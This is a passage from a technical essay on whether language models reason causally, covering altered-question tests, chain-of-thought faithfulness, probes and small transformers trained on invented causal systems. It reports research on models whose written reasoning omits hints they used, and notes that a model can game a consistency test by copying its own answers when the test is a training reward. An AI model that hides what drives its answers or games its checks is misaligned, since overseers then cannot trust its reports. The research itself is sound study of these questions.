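Recall of facts can't easily explain these scores, because there are no facts about A and C to recall. But GPT-4 was given a different prompt, so the improvement is partly due to better instructions. Following a described algorithm is also easier than knowing which one to use. Most importantly, the reasoning models were tested only on the standard questions. The relabelled versions revealed GPT-3's weakness, and without results on them we don't know how much o3-mini relies on the letters.

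### Stories that contradict expectations

A story can also conflict with prior knowledge. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote stories in which a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which unexpectedly makes someone happier. They then asked whether the job leads to happiness in the story. The story implies that it does, but a model that relies on what usually happens will answer no.

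Other stories told events in reverse causal order. One begins with a charity fundraiser made possible by a wine tasting, then explains that an art exhibition had led to the wine tasting. A model that treats the first event mentioned as the cause will get this backwards. Three graduate students recovered the right order in over 98% of a sample of 150 stories. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order and much worse on the reversed ones, especially the long ones.

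The researchers also compared three ways of getting an answer. They could ask directly, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or have the model list all the causal links in the story and let a program work out the answer from the list. For stories based on links from a large database of causal claims, the accuracy was:

| Stories | No conflict, asked directly | Conflict, asked directly | Conflict, step by step | Conflict, from listed links |
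|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 99.8% | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Assembled from sentences on the web | 90.9% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The model could extract the right links from a story and still answer a direct question about it wrongly. Its own list of those links helped it answer, but not when the researchers also gave it the reversed story. Failing an altered question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may have the ability and not use it. Other researchers look for a similar gap between models' internal states and their answers.

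The comparison favours the list in one respect, because the program and the answer key both assume that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This isn't always true. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, but few people would say that the boulder saved her life. A model might reject the study's link between streambank erosion and higher prices for a similar reason, but this seems unlikely to explain a drop of more than 30 points. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and their results with step-by-step prompting may not predict well how models trained to reason would perform.

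### Changing a question and changing it back

All these tests need someone to know the right answer. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose one that doesn't. The model answers a question, answers it again after a change, and answers a third time after undoing the change. The test, called double counterfactual consistency, checks whether the first and last answers match:

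$$\mathrm{DCC} = \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}(T{=}0, Z) = \hat{Y}'(T{=}0, Z)\}$$

Here $T$ is the part of the question that changes, $Z$ is the rest, and the value is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. For example, a model might calculate that 70% of the hospital's patients would recover if all of them were treated. If four in five patients were severe cases, the figure would be 58%, and if that share went back to half, it should be 70% again.

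Lin and colleagues tried this test on small open models with school mathematics problems, competition mathematics and short computer programs. On the school problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised solutions. On the programs, most were consistent more often than they were right. The researchers also used the test to filter responses, sampling new ones until the two answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average.

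The test is weak evidence of causal reasoning because B, C and D would all pass it. Each gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question, and the restored question is the same as the original. C would pass even without reading the change. Nobody checks the answer to the altered question, which is the only one that depends on predicting what the change does.

A model can also pass by copying, since all three answers are part of one continuous output. Lin and colleagues recognise that a model may learn to repeat itself when the test serves as a training reward, and they suggest stopping the training early or running the three steps separately. Separate steps would prevent copying but would not expose B, C or D. The test does measure whether a model can keep track of a change and reverse it, and a model that can't do this will have trouble with counterfactuals.

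### What a pass can establish

Altered questions can support a definite claim if the tester says which alterations the claim covers. Suppose a program draws the hospital's seven probabilities (the share of severe cases, two for treatment and four for recovery) at random, and a model answers 300 such questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1% or more, it would do this less than 5% of the time. The tester can be fairly confident that the model answers at least 99% of questions generated this way correctly.

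The claim covers only the range the program draws from. If the treatment always affects severe and mild patients in the same direction, a model that uses only the data on severe patients will pass all 300 questions, and would still pass if there were 300,000. It will fail if the treatment raises recovery from 40% to 50% among severe patients and lowers it from 90% to 70% among mild ones. With equal numbers of each, treating everyone would then reduce overall recovery from 65% to 60%. Knowing that a model is reliable within a stated range is still useful, since a hospital may care more about whether the answers are right than about how the model produces them.

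Even if a model answers every question correctly, it could be using any of several methods. Procedure A averages the recovery rates of treated patients over the two groups, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. Statisticians sometimes instead weight each treated patient by 1 divided by the probability that a patient in that group gets the treatment. Each treated severe patient then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5. In the original records, 200 treated severe patients and 90 treated mild patients recovered, so the weighted total is 200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 700 recoveries out of 1,000, or 70% again.

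The two methods give the same answer to every version of the question in which both kinds of patient have some chance of treatment, so those answers can't show which method a model used. Only a model that weights patients, rather than averaging over groups, has to compute something like 1.25 and 5. A researcher therefore has to look at what happens between the question and the answer to identify the method.

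## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Many recent models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the question is how much recovery would rise if the hospital treated everyone, a model might write:

1. Half the patients are severe cases.
2. With treatment, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70 of patients recover.
3. Without treatment, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 recover.
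4. The treatment adds 10 percentage points.

The written figures are better evidence than "10 points" alone. A model that weighted individual patients would probably have written 1.25 and 5, and one that compared raw rates would have written 58% and 72%. If the figures are new, the network must also have calculated them.

The model may not have used its written steps to reach the answer. A transformer adds each token it writes to its input, so line 4 can draw on lines 2 and 3. But attention also gives line 4 direct access to the question and to anything the network computed while reading it.

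### Three graphs for one text

| Role of the text | Causal graph | Effect on the answer of changing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the answer | question → text → answer | The answer changes |
| Accompanies the answer | text ← question → answer | None |
| Justifies the answer | question → draft answer, then text ← draft answer → answer | None |

The justification graph needs a draft answer, an internal state that forms before the model writes anything, because the printed answer comes after the text and so can't affect it. Real models may mix these graphs. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call reasoning faithful when the information that determines the answer travels through the text instead of bypassing it.

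Models sometimes form a draft answer before writing out their reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) describes asking Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. A tool that translates internal states into words ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia". In controlled arithmetic problems, however, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues found that models computed the answer while writing the steps (*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*).

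A researcher could test whether the text guides the answer by changing 0.70 in line 2 to 0.75, deleting line 4 and asking for the final figure immediately. If it does, the answer should change from 10 points to 15. As a control, the researcher could rewrite 0.70 as 70%, which should leave the answer at 10. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) similarly pairs an edit to one intermediate value, with a program to recompute the correct answer, with an edit that preserves the meaning.

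A changed answer is stronger evidence that the model used the edited figure if it is the exact answer that figure implies. If an edit makes the model answer 3 or 40, it may only have disturbed the computation, whereas 15 is hard to reach without using the edited figure. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this stricter criterion to internal states and argues that ordinary text edits overstate how much models use their steps.

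Editing the text cannot show whether it accompanies the answer or justifies it, because the text has no effect on the answer in either graph. A researcher would have to change the draft answer and see whether the text changed to match. An easier but less precise test is to add hints to questions and check whether models that use them admit it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used this test. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* reports its average admission rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

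A text that leaves out a hint might still guide the answer, because the hint could change the written steps and those steps could then produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) calls this incompleteness, and reports that in some models more than half of the texts that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is stricter and requires a faithful text to disclose everything critical to the conclusion. An incomplete text could still meet the weaker standard that matters here, which is that the written calculation produces the answer.

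### Random text in place of the model's own

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested five ordinary language models and five reasoning models on six mathematics and logic tasks. They replaced each model's written steps with random reasoning and measured how far accuracy fell. In a separate test, they kept the steps and added an opinion to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong.

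They then gave each pair of model and task one of four labels. In a "chain", only the steps affect the answer, and in a "common cause", only the instruction does. In "full connection", both do, and in "isolation", neither does.

| Model and task | Own steps | Random steps | Misleading opinion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, nine-digit addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% | Common cause |
| GPT-4, three-digit multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% | Chain |
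| GPT-4, school word problems | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | Isolation |
| DeepSeek-R1, nine-digit addition | 99.6% | 27.8% | 97.8% | Full connection |
| DeepSeek-R1, three-digit multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% | 98.2% | Chain |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition mathematics | 96.2% | 85.8% | 96.0% | Chain |

GPT-4 evidently needed its written steps to multiply, but it could add without them. This fits *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which proposes that models rely more on written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. A result from one task may therefore not carry over to another, and none of Fu and colleagues' tasks was about causes in the world.

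Ordinary models received the "chain" label in 30% of cases and reasoning models in 63%. The type of training seems to matter more than writing at length. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included rewards for correct answers, each had a chain on five of the six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output each had a chain on three, the same number as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model. One possible reason is that rewarding correct answers favours steps that help to reach them, while imitation favours only steps that look like the originals.

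The labels depend on whether an effect is statistically significant, not how large it is, so DeepSeek-R1 is labelled as having a "chain" on competition mathematics even though it still got 86% right with random steps. Fu and colleagues also split a reasoning model's text into a long section of thinking and a shorter explanation, and randomised one while keeping the other. With its thinking randomised and its explanation kept, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6% on the same problems. It could have taken the answer from whichever part was kept, and only randomising both would show how well it does without either.

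"Isolation" is also ambiguous. Fu and colleagues liken it to memorising answers, but GPT-4 could have solved the school problems inside the network without needing the written reasoning. Those results fit two of the three graphs, accompaniment and justification.

### Replacing the states behind the text

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, kept the written reasoning unchanged and altered the model's internal states at those positions. They ran each model with and without written reasoning, then patched states from the run without it into the run with it. At each layer, they measured how much this lowered the log-probability of the reference answer. As a control, they patched the same number of random positions outside the reasoning.

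With $\Delta_{\text{text}}$ for the drop from patching the reasoning and $\Delta_{\text{placebo}}$ for the drop from the placebo, their index at layer $\ell$ is, apart from safeguards against very small numbers,

$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{text}} - \Delta_{\text{placebo}})}{\Delta_{\text{text}} + \Delta_{\text{placebo}}}$$

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an index of 0.5. An index of 1 would mean that only patching the reasoning had an effect. These are some of the averages across layers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts:

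| Model | Average index |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 |
| DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model | 0.014 |
| phi-4 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 |

The researchers suggest that training for reasoning explains why Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores far above phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. The Qwen3 results make this less convincing, since Fu and colleagues list Qwen3 among the leading reasoning models. School mathematics problems that needed more intermediate computation tended to have a higher index, which is consistent with GPT-4's results on addition and multiplication.

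A low index doesn't show that a model ignored its written reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge, attention may move the useful information out of the reasoning positions in the early layers, so patching those positions in later layers has no effect. The index is also zero when the placebo does as much damage as the real patch. And an average over 40 layers can hide a strong effect in one of them. Phi-4's average would be the same if one layer had an index of 0.26 and the other 39 had zero.

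### Why recovery from an error is ambiguous

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited a model's reasoning partway through and let the model continue. They used nine open reasoning models and made seven kinds of edit at five points in the text. Some edits were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about another topic.

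In one problem, the model must find a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, equals 12 less than nine times the original number. The equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation.

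For each edited text, the researchers sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Most models were close to perfectly robust on 600 mathematics problems, and results were similar on 231 science and 326 logic problems, some of which required causal judgements.

A model may reach the right answer despite an error in its written reasoning because it notices the error and corrects it, or because the network can get the answer from the question without using the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore concludes too much when it treats such answers as showing that the model did not depend on the written steps, since a model that corrects an error in its text is still using the text.

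Several of von Recum and colleagues' results are hard to explain unless the written reasoning has some effect. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after a passage on an unrelated topic raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points when the passage came early. Paraphrasing, which kept the content, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. It also removed expressions of doubt, and the models then used fewer of them in their own continuations. The wording clearly affects the answer, but these results don't show that the answer comes from a particular calculation in the text.

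Other features of the study make recovery without the text more likely. The researchers kept only problems that all the models had solved, including a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so many of the problems would have been easy for the larger models. When the smallest model continued QwQ-32B's reasoning from the 30% point, it was robust in 67.1% of cases, compared with 65.3% when it continued its own. The stronger model's start may have helped so little because the hard part of the problem came later.

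A researcher could separate the two explanations by stopping the model right after the error and asking for its answer. If the model answers incorrectly at that point but correctly when allowed to continue, the later text corrects the error. If it answers correctly right away, it either never needed the step or corrected the error internally.

Deleting steps raises a similar problem. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes. If a model has written "70% recover with treatment" three times, deleting one instance may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on at least one being there. Zhao, Sun and colleagues find that most written steps have little causal effect and conclude that they are decorative, but repetition could explain some of these small effects.

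### Hiding everything but the stated inputs

One can try to prevent a model from bypassing its written reasoning instead of testing whether it does. In *Causal Chain of Thought*, Gjoreski (2026) breaks a problem into small sub-questions and graphs which ones depend on which. The model answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains only the answers that sub-question directly depends on. For the last sub-question in the hospital problem, the model might receive only the figures 70% and 60% and have to find the difference. It could not look back at the raw rates, so changing 70% to 75% should change its answer to 15 points.

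Across a range of reasoning tests, this made answers more sensitive to changes in the intermediate steps than the best alternative did, by 12 percentage points on average and up to 21, while accuracy stayed competitive. But the arrows in this graph connect steps of the calculation, not causes in the hospital, so a model could follow them and still apply the wrong formula. If the same model writes the sub-questions, it chooses the formula before the isolation begins. The method also creates a different system from the one that normally answers, so its results don't show how the normal system works.

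### Whether the text is part of the reasoner

If a model gets causal questions right only when it can write, and edits to its text change its answers as they should, some would say that it can reason causally, because the text is part of the system that does the reasoning. People also need pen and paper for most of CLadder's questions, and a statistician who uses them is still considered competent. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if it plays the right role. Richens and Everitt's theorem also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning happens inside the model or in its text.

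This view makes the experiments above more important, because text can be part of the reasoner only if it helps produce the answer. A justification written to fit a draft answer doesn't help produce that answer.

In a thought experiment described by TecnoAndroid, researchers at Bar-Ilan University imagine someone solving a problem at a blackboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can leave only one word each time. The words help solve the problem, but they don't record the thinking in between. Similarly, a network computes each token of its written reasoning internally, including the tokens that commit it to a method, and the text doesn't record that computation.

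If the hospital's doctors had assigned the treatment by coin toss and recorded severity afterwards, and the treatment itself had made many cases severe, all the numbers in the table could be the same. But the raw comparison would then be right, and treating everyone would lower recovery by 14 percentage points. A model that had merely learned to average over the groups whenever a question contains two of them would still write out the same calculation, and would get the wrong answer.

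A better model might write "severity was measured after treatment, so I should not adjust for it". If it did this reliably across unfamiliar stories, and its answers followed from what it wrote, it would be reasonable to say that the model and its text together can reason causally about such cases. The network might represent the order of events and what affects what, or it might have learned a phrase that goes with "recorded afterwards". Which of these is true depends on what happened inside the network before it wrote that sentence.

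## Small models trained on known causal systems

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can seldom rule out that it is repeating a memorized answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing causal systems, generating text about them with a program, and training a small network only on that text. They then know the systems' true equations and all of the training text. If they leave out all counterfactual questions about one system, the network can't answer those questions by repeating memorized answers.

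### 59,049 systems in an invented language

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, used this design to test Pearl's claim that training on prediction cannot yield causal knowledge. Each of their systems has four variables and equations of the form

$$V_j := w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}V_i + U_j$$

where $w_{jj}$ is a constant, $w_{ij}$ is the effect of $V_i$ on $V_j$, and $U_j$ is a little random noise. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. There are ten weights, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems, and the researchers used them all.

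A transformer with about 38 million parameters was trained to predict the next token in two kinds of string. Both start with an arbitrary four-letter name for the system. A data string then lists interventions (values set from outside) on at most two variables, and the noisy values that result. An inference string gives one or two observations and at most two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answers (a mean and a standard deviation for each variable).

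Suppose one system has $V_2 := 1 + V_1 + U_2$, and someone observes $V_1 = 0.5$ and $V_2 = 1.8$. What would $V_2$ have been if $V_1$ had been −2? The noise $U_2$ is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the answer is 1 − 2 + 0.3 = −0.7. The prompt identifies the system only by name, so the network must have learned both the system's weights and how to use them.

For 1,000 systems chosen at random, the network saw data strings but no inference strings.

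| Systems | Network's average error | Average error of a naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Data and inference strings in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

The baseline gives the same average answer to every question. Answers have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means the network's answers were usually exactly right. It cannot have memorised counterfactual answers about the 1,000 systems, because its training data contained none. Butkus and Kriegeskorte write in a longer version of the paper that the network must have combined structures it discovered with a method of inference it learned.

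The network had an easier task than a scientist does. Variables affect only those with higher numbers, so the network never had to work out the direction of a link. Each of the 1,000 systems also had 20 near neighbours that differed in a single weight, and nearly all of them came with inference strings. The test therefore shows that the network can fill gaps in a dense grid of similar systems, but not how it would handle a fifth variable or a different form of equation.

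The result doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem either. The two coin models gave the same results in every experiment but different counterfactuals, and no two of these systems do that. The network could learn this from the inference strings, which contain correct counterfactual answers for 58,049 systems. It received causal information as text, and the researchers think ordinary writing provides it too. Their example is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then works out that she can reach the garden whether the cake makes her larger or smaller.

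### Reading and rewriting a weight

Butkus and Kriegeskorte next looked for each causal system's weights in the network's internal states. They trained linear probes on the states at the last letter of each system's name, then tested the probes on 1,000 other systems. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Weights | What they are | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| $w_{11}$ | The constant for $V_1$ | 100% |
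| $w_{22}$, $w_{33}$, $w_{44}$ | The other constants | 70%, 56%, 50% |
| $w_{12}$, $w_{23}$, $w_{34}$ | Effects on the next variable | 76%, 77%, 69% |
| $w_{13}$, $w_{24}$, $w_{14}$ | Effects that skip a variable | 67%, 66%, 65% |

These numbers are too low to explain the network's answers. If the network represented $w_{44}$ only as accurately as the probe recovers it, its answers would be off by at least 1 on half the questions that depend on that constant. Its average error was about 0.02, so it must have had information that the probe missed. It might store some weights in a nonlinear form, or finish computing them at later tokens.

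The model might also store something other than the weights, such as each variable's usual value and the overall effect of each variable on each other one. $V_1$ has no causes, so its usual value is $w_{11}$. No variable lies between $V_1$ and $V_2$, so the overall effect of $V_1$ on $V_2$ is $w_{12}$. But the overall effect of $V_1$ on $V_3$ is $w_{13} + w_{12}w_{23}$, and a linear probe would struggle to recover $w_{13}$ from that sum. This is only a guess. It fits the rough order of the scores, but it doesn't explain why the probe for $w_{12}$ stops at 76%.

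The researchers then adjusted the internal states in layer 3, step by step, until the probe's output for $w_{12}$ changed from 0 to 1. The test question gave observed values of −0.8 for $V_1$ and −0.3 for $V_4$, and the network had to predict what would have happened if $V_3$ had been set to 0.9. After the edit, its answers matched the correct ones for a system in which $w_{12}$ was 1.

This is better evidence than decoding alone, because the edit had an effect that the researchers could calculate in advance. Only two of the four answers test it, though, because $V_1$ would be −0.8 and $V_3$ would be 0.9 whatever $w_{12}$ was. The short paper also shows only this example, so readers can't tell how often such edits work. In layer 3, the probe for $w_{12}$ was right only 40% of the time, so it is surprising that the edit worked so well.

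### Learning to experiment by imitation

A network might also learn from text how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to imitate an expert experimenter only by predicting the expert's actions. In each episode, the expert faced a new system of five variables, A to E. It set each variable once, observed the others, and then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most.

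In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E, and the agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also resembled the expert's more than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations.

So the agent had learned a strategy that works on causal links it has never seen. But the strategy need not include a causal graph. An agent can set D and see how much E responds, so it can rank the variables by overall effect without knowing what lies between them. The agent also needs to run experiments at test time. In another version, a cue marked which five of ten variables mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it hadn't seen.

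Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents on data that could not identify which feature caused a reward, because the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture. Some agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When the researchers later separated the three features, these agents chose by shape, while agents whose explanations had mentioned colour chose by colour.

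The same group also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four sample episodes in which an experimenter found out which of an object's features mattered. This was always one of two features in the samples, but the test used a third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the samples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had picked samples that worked well on the two familiar features, so a prompt with samples not selected this way might do worse.

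### Working out a system from the prompt

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had learned about each system during training. A chat assistant often meets a system for the first time in the prompt, as it would with the hospital. Next-token training can favour learning from the prompt too. Suppose each training sequence comes from its own system $\theta$, and the order of the examples within it makes no difference. The best possible prediction is then

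$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int P(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,d\theta$$

where $\pi$ says how plausible each system is after the examples so far. A network that gets close to this has to narrow down which system it is dealing with.

Suppose every system has the form $Y := \theta X + U$. In the prompt, $Y$ was 5 when $X$ was 1, and would have been 3 if $X$ had been 0. The noise $U$ is the same in both cases, so $\theta$ is 2. In a new case, $X$ is 4 and $Y$ is 9. If $X$ had been 1, $Y$ would have been 9 − 2 × 3 = 3.

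A network can get this right without computing the noise, by using the rule $Y' = Y + \theta(X' - X)$. The rule works for every system of this form and fails for others. Suppose noise multiplies the cause, so that $Y := UX$. If $X = 4$ and $Y = 12$, then $U = 3$, and $Y$ would have been 3 with $X = 1$. The rule with $\theta = 2$ gives 6. A network could therefore score perfectly on linear systems with a method that fails on other kinds of equation, and this applies to Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network as well.

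### Causal graphs of board games

The rules of a game are another known causal system. In Othello, each move flips some of the opponent's discs, which makes certain later moves possible. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) examined two game-playing networks in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. Other researchers had trained one on records of about 132,000 real Othello games and the other on records of 2.9 million real chess games. Neither network had any information about the board or the rules.

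In a linear SCM with direct effects $G$, the variables are $(I-G)^{-1}$ times the noise terms. In a transformer's last attention step, the output vectors are the attention weights times another set of vectors. Rohekar and colleagues treat the two formulas as equivalent, so they take rescaled attention weights to measure how much each move affects each later one. They then run independence tests on the result to remove indirect links, and score how clearly the tests separate dependent moves from independent ones.

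The networks were tested on sequences of random legal moves, which look different from the moves of people trying to win. The Othello network's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% of the time after 15 moves. Both networks made legal moves more often when the causal structure was clear. Switching off the attention heads with the clearest structure hurt performance more than switching off those with the least clear structure.

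An unusual position might disrupt a network's attention and also lead it to an illegal move, with no causal graph involved. The researchers can partly answer this objection, because raw attention weights barely distinguished legal from illegal moves, while the full set of independence tests did distinguish them for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. But the link between attention and an SCM remains an assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that attention alone supports only the first level of the causal ladder. A more direct test would change an early move and check whether the network's predictions change only where the rules require it.

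### Effects as clues to their causes

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) reports the less encouraging result that transformers with ordinary next-token training also use tokens that are not causally relevant. Arpit's program generates values for 64 variables in a fixed causal graph. It computes each value from the variable's direct causes, then flips its sign with some probability, 25% in most experiments. The transformer reads a list of variables and values. In the test, it has to predict the value one variable had before any flip, and that variable's direct causes always appear earlier in the list.

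Suppose the causes give a variable the value 4, which becomes −4 a quarter of the time. It has one effect, which copies the recorded value and then flips its own sign a quarter of the time. A network that minimises squared error on the recorded values has a reason to look at the effect:

| | Best guess | Average squared error on the recorded value | Average squared error on the value the causes imply |
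|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Uses the effect | 3.2 if it is 4, 0 if it is −4 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

Training rewards the second strategy, even though it does worse in the test. Arpit proves that this happens in general when effects can come before the variable to predict. Networks trained on lists in random order followed this pattern and did worst on lists that had no effects to use.

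Using the effects can be reasonable, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. It is a mistake when the question is what the causes would produce, which is a question about an intervention. Arpit's training text contains no interventions, while Butkus and Kriegeskorte's marks every intervention, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

The explanation above doesn't account for the failure of another set of networks. Causes always came before effects in their training lists, so they could never use an effect as a clue. When the test put effects first, their predictions changed anyway, and their errors grew sharply with the number of effects. Wider networks and more data helped when few effects came first but made little difference when many did. The largest network had only 85 million parameters, and much larger ones could behave differently.

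Arpit's remedy is to show the network each list twice, once with the effects after the variable and once with them before it, and train it to make the second prediction match the first. This gave the lowest errors in every group of test lists. A version of it also helped with school mathematics problems with distracting text.

Studies of other kinds of sequence have been more favourable. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, a forecasting transformer's sensitivity to past measurements reveals the causal graph. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, prove that a lower next-token loss lowers an upper bound on the error in a graph recovered from event logs. Measurements and logs list events in the order they happened, so effects don't come before their causes, whereas prose often states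 the effect first, as in "the patient died because the infection had spread".

### Rewards for right answers

Today's language models also learn from rewards. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used rewards to further train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. A program generated the test systems at random, so the models couldn't have known the answers in advance.

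Each prompt described a complete causal model of ten yes-or-no variables and asked for a probability at one of Pearl's three levels. One group of models received a reward for reasoning to an answer within 0.01 of the correct probability. A comparison group learned from the correct answers and replied without reasoning. The researchers trained models on one level at a time and tested them on all three.

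For the 7B and 32B models, training with rewards worked better than the comparison method on associations and interventions, and also when the models were tested at a different level from the one they were trained on. It worked worse for the 3B model, and for models of every size when they were both trained and tested on counterfactuals. The 3B model rarely managed the calculation before training, and afterwards it stopped trying and just gave an answer. In the larger models, training with rewards reduced several kinds of error, including confusion between intervening and observing.

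Training at one level may help with the others largely because all three use similar arithmetic. Each involves summing over the variables that the question doesn't mention, as the hospital calculation does with severity. The prompt also states the whole causal model, which removes the difference in knowledge that separates the levels in Pearl's theory. Lu and colleagues point out that this even makes interventions easier than associations. The two groups also differed in whether they could reason in writing, which matters a great deal. A 32B model that was asked to reason but had no extra training beat the 32B model trained to answer directly.

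### From invented languages to the web

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network learned through next-token prediction to give right answers about unfamiliar interventions and counterfactuals. Large language models share their basic architecture and training objective with these small networks, so training on next-token prediction does not rule out the same ability in models trained on the web.

Large language models learn from very different text than these small models do. In the invented language, every system has one name, every intervention is marked, and every answer is correct. A web page might say that patients on a drug did better without mentioning how they came to be on it. Another might describe the same patients under a different name and get the result wrong. The web also contains textbooks on causal inference and millions of explanations, which Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest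 could help a lot. Nobody has measured how much this help offsets the omissions and errors.

Recall also works better for models trained on web text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's systems allow over nine billion possible questions with just one observation and one intervention, far too many for their network to memorise the answers. But a model trained on the web can store "smoking causes cancer" with very little capacity, and that answer will be right nearly every time the subject comes up.

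Researchers can also use the small networks to check the tools they apply to large ones. When the probe for $w_{44}$ scored 50%, the network's almost perfect answers showed that the probe had missed information the network was using. If a probe scored 50% on whether a commercial model takes the severity of a patient's condition into account, researchers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information or held it in a form the probe can't read.

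## Reading causal information from internal states

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained probes on the internal states of a small network. Probing large models has led to the claim that some models' internal states contain the right answer to a causal question even when the models give the wrong one.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of how ill a patient is. She runs it on several hundred prompts about severe and mild cases and saves one internal state from each, usually at the last token of the prompt. Each state is a vector $h$ of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which she labels $y = 1$ for a severe case or $y = 0$ for a mild one. A linear probe converts the vector into a probability that the case is severe:

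$$g(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each coordinate of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. If a state had only two coordinates, $h = (2, -1)$, and the probe had $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log g(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-g(h_i))\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

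The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts.

A high score could mean that the information is present in the state, that it is easy to read, or that the network uses it.

Being able to read an answer from a model's states with a probe is little evidence that the model worked it out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a network's states lose nothing from the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The figures in the hospital prompt determine whether the treatment helps, so a large probe could calculate the answer from states that only stored those figures, even if the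 model had not calculated it.

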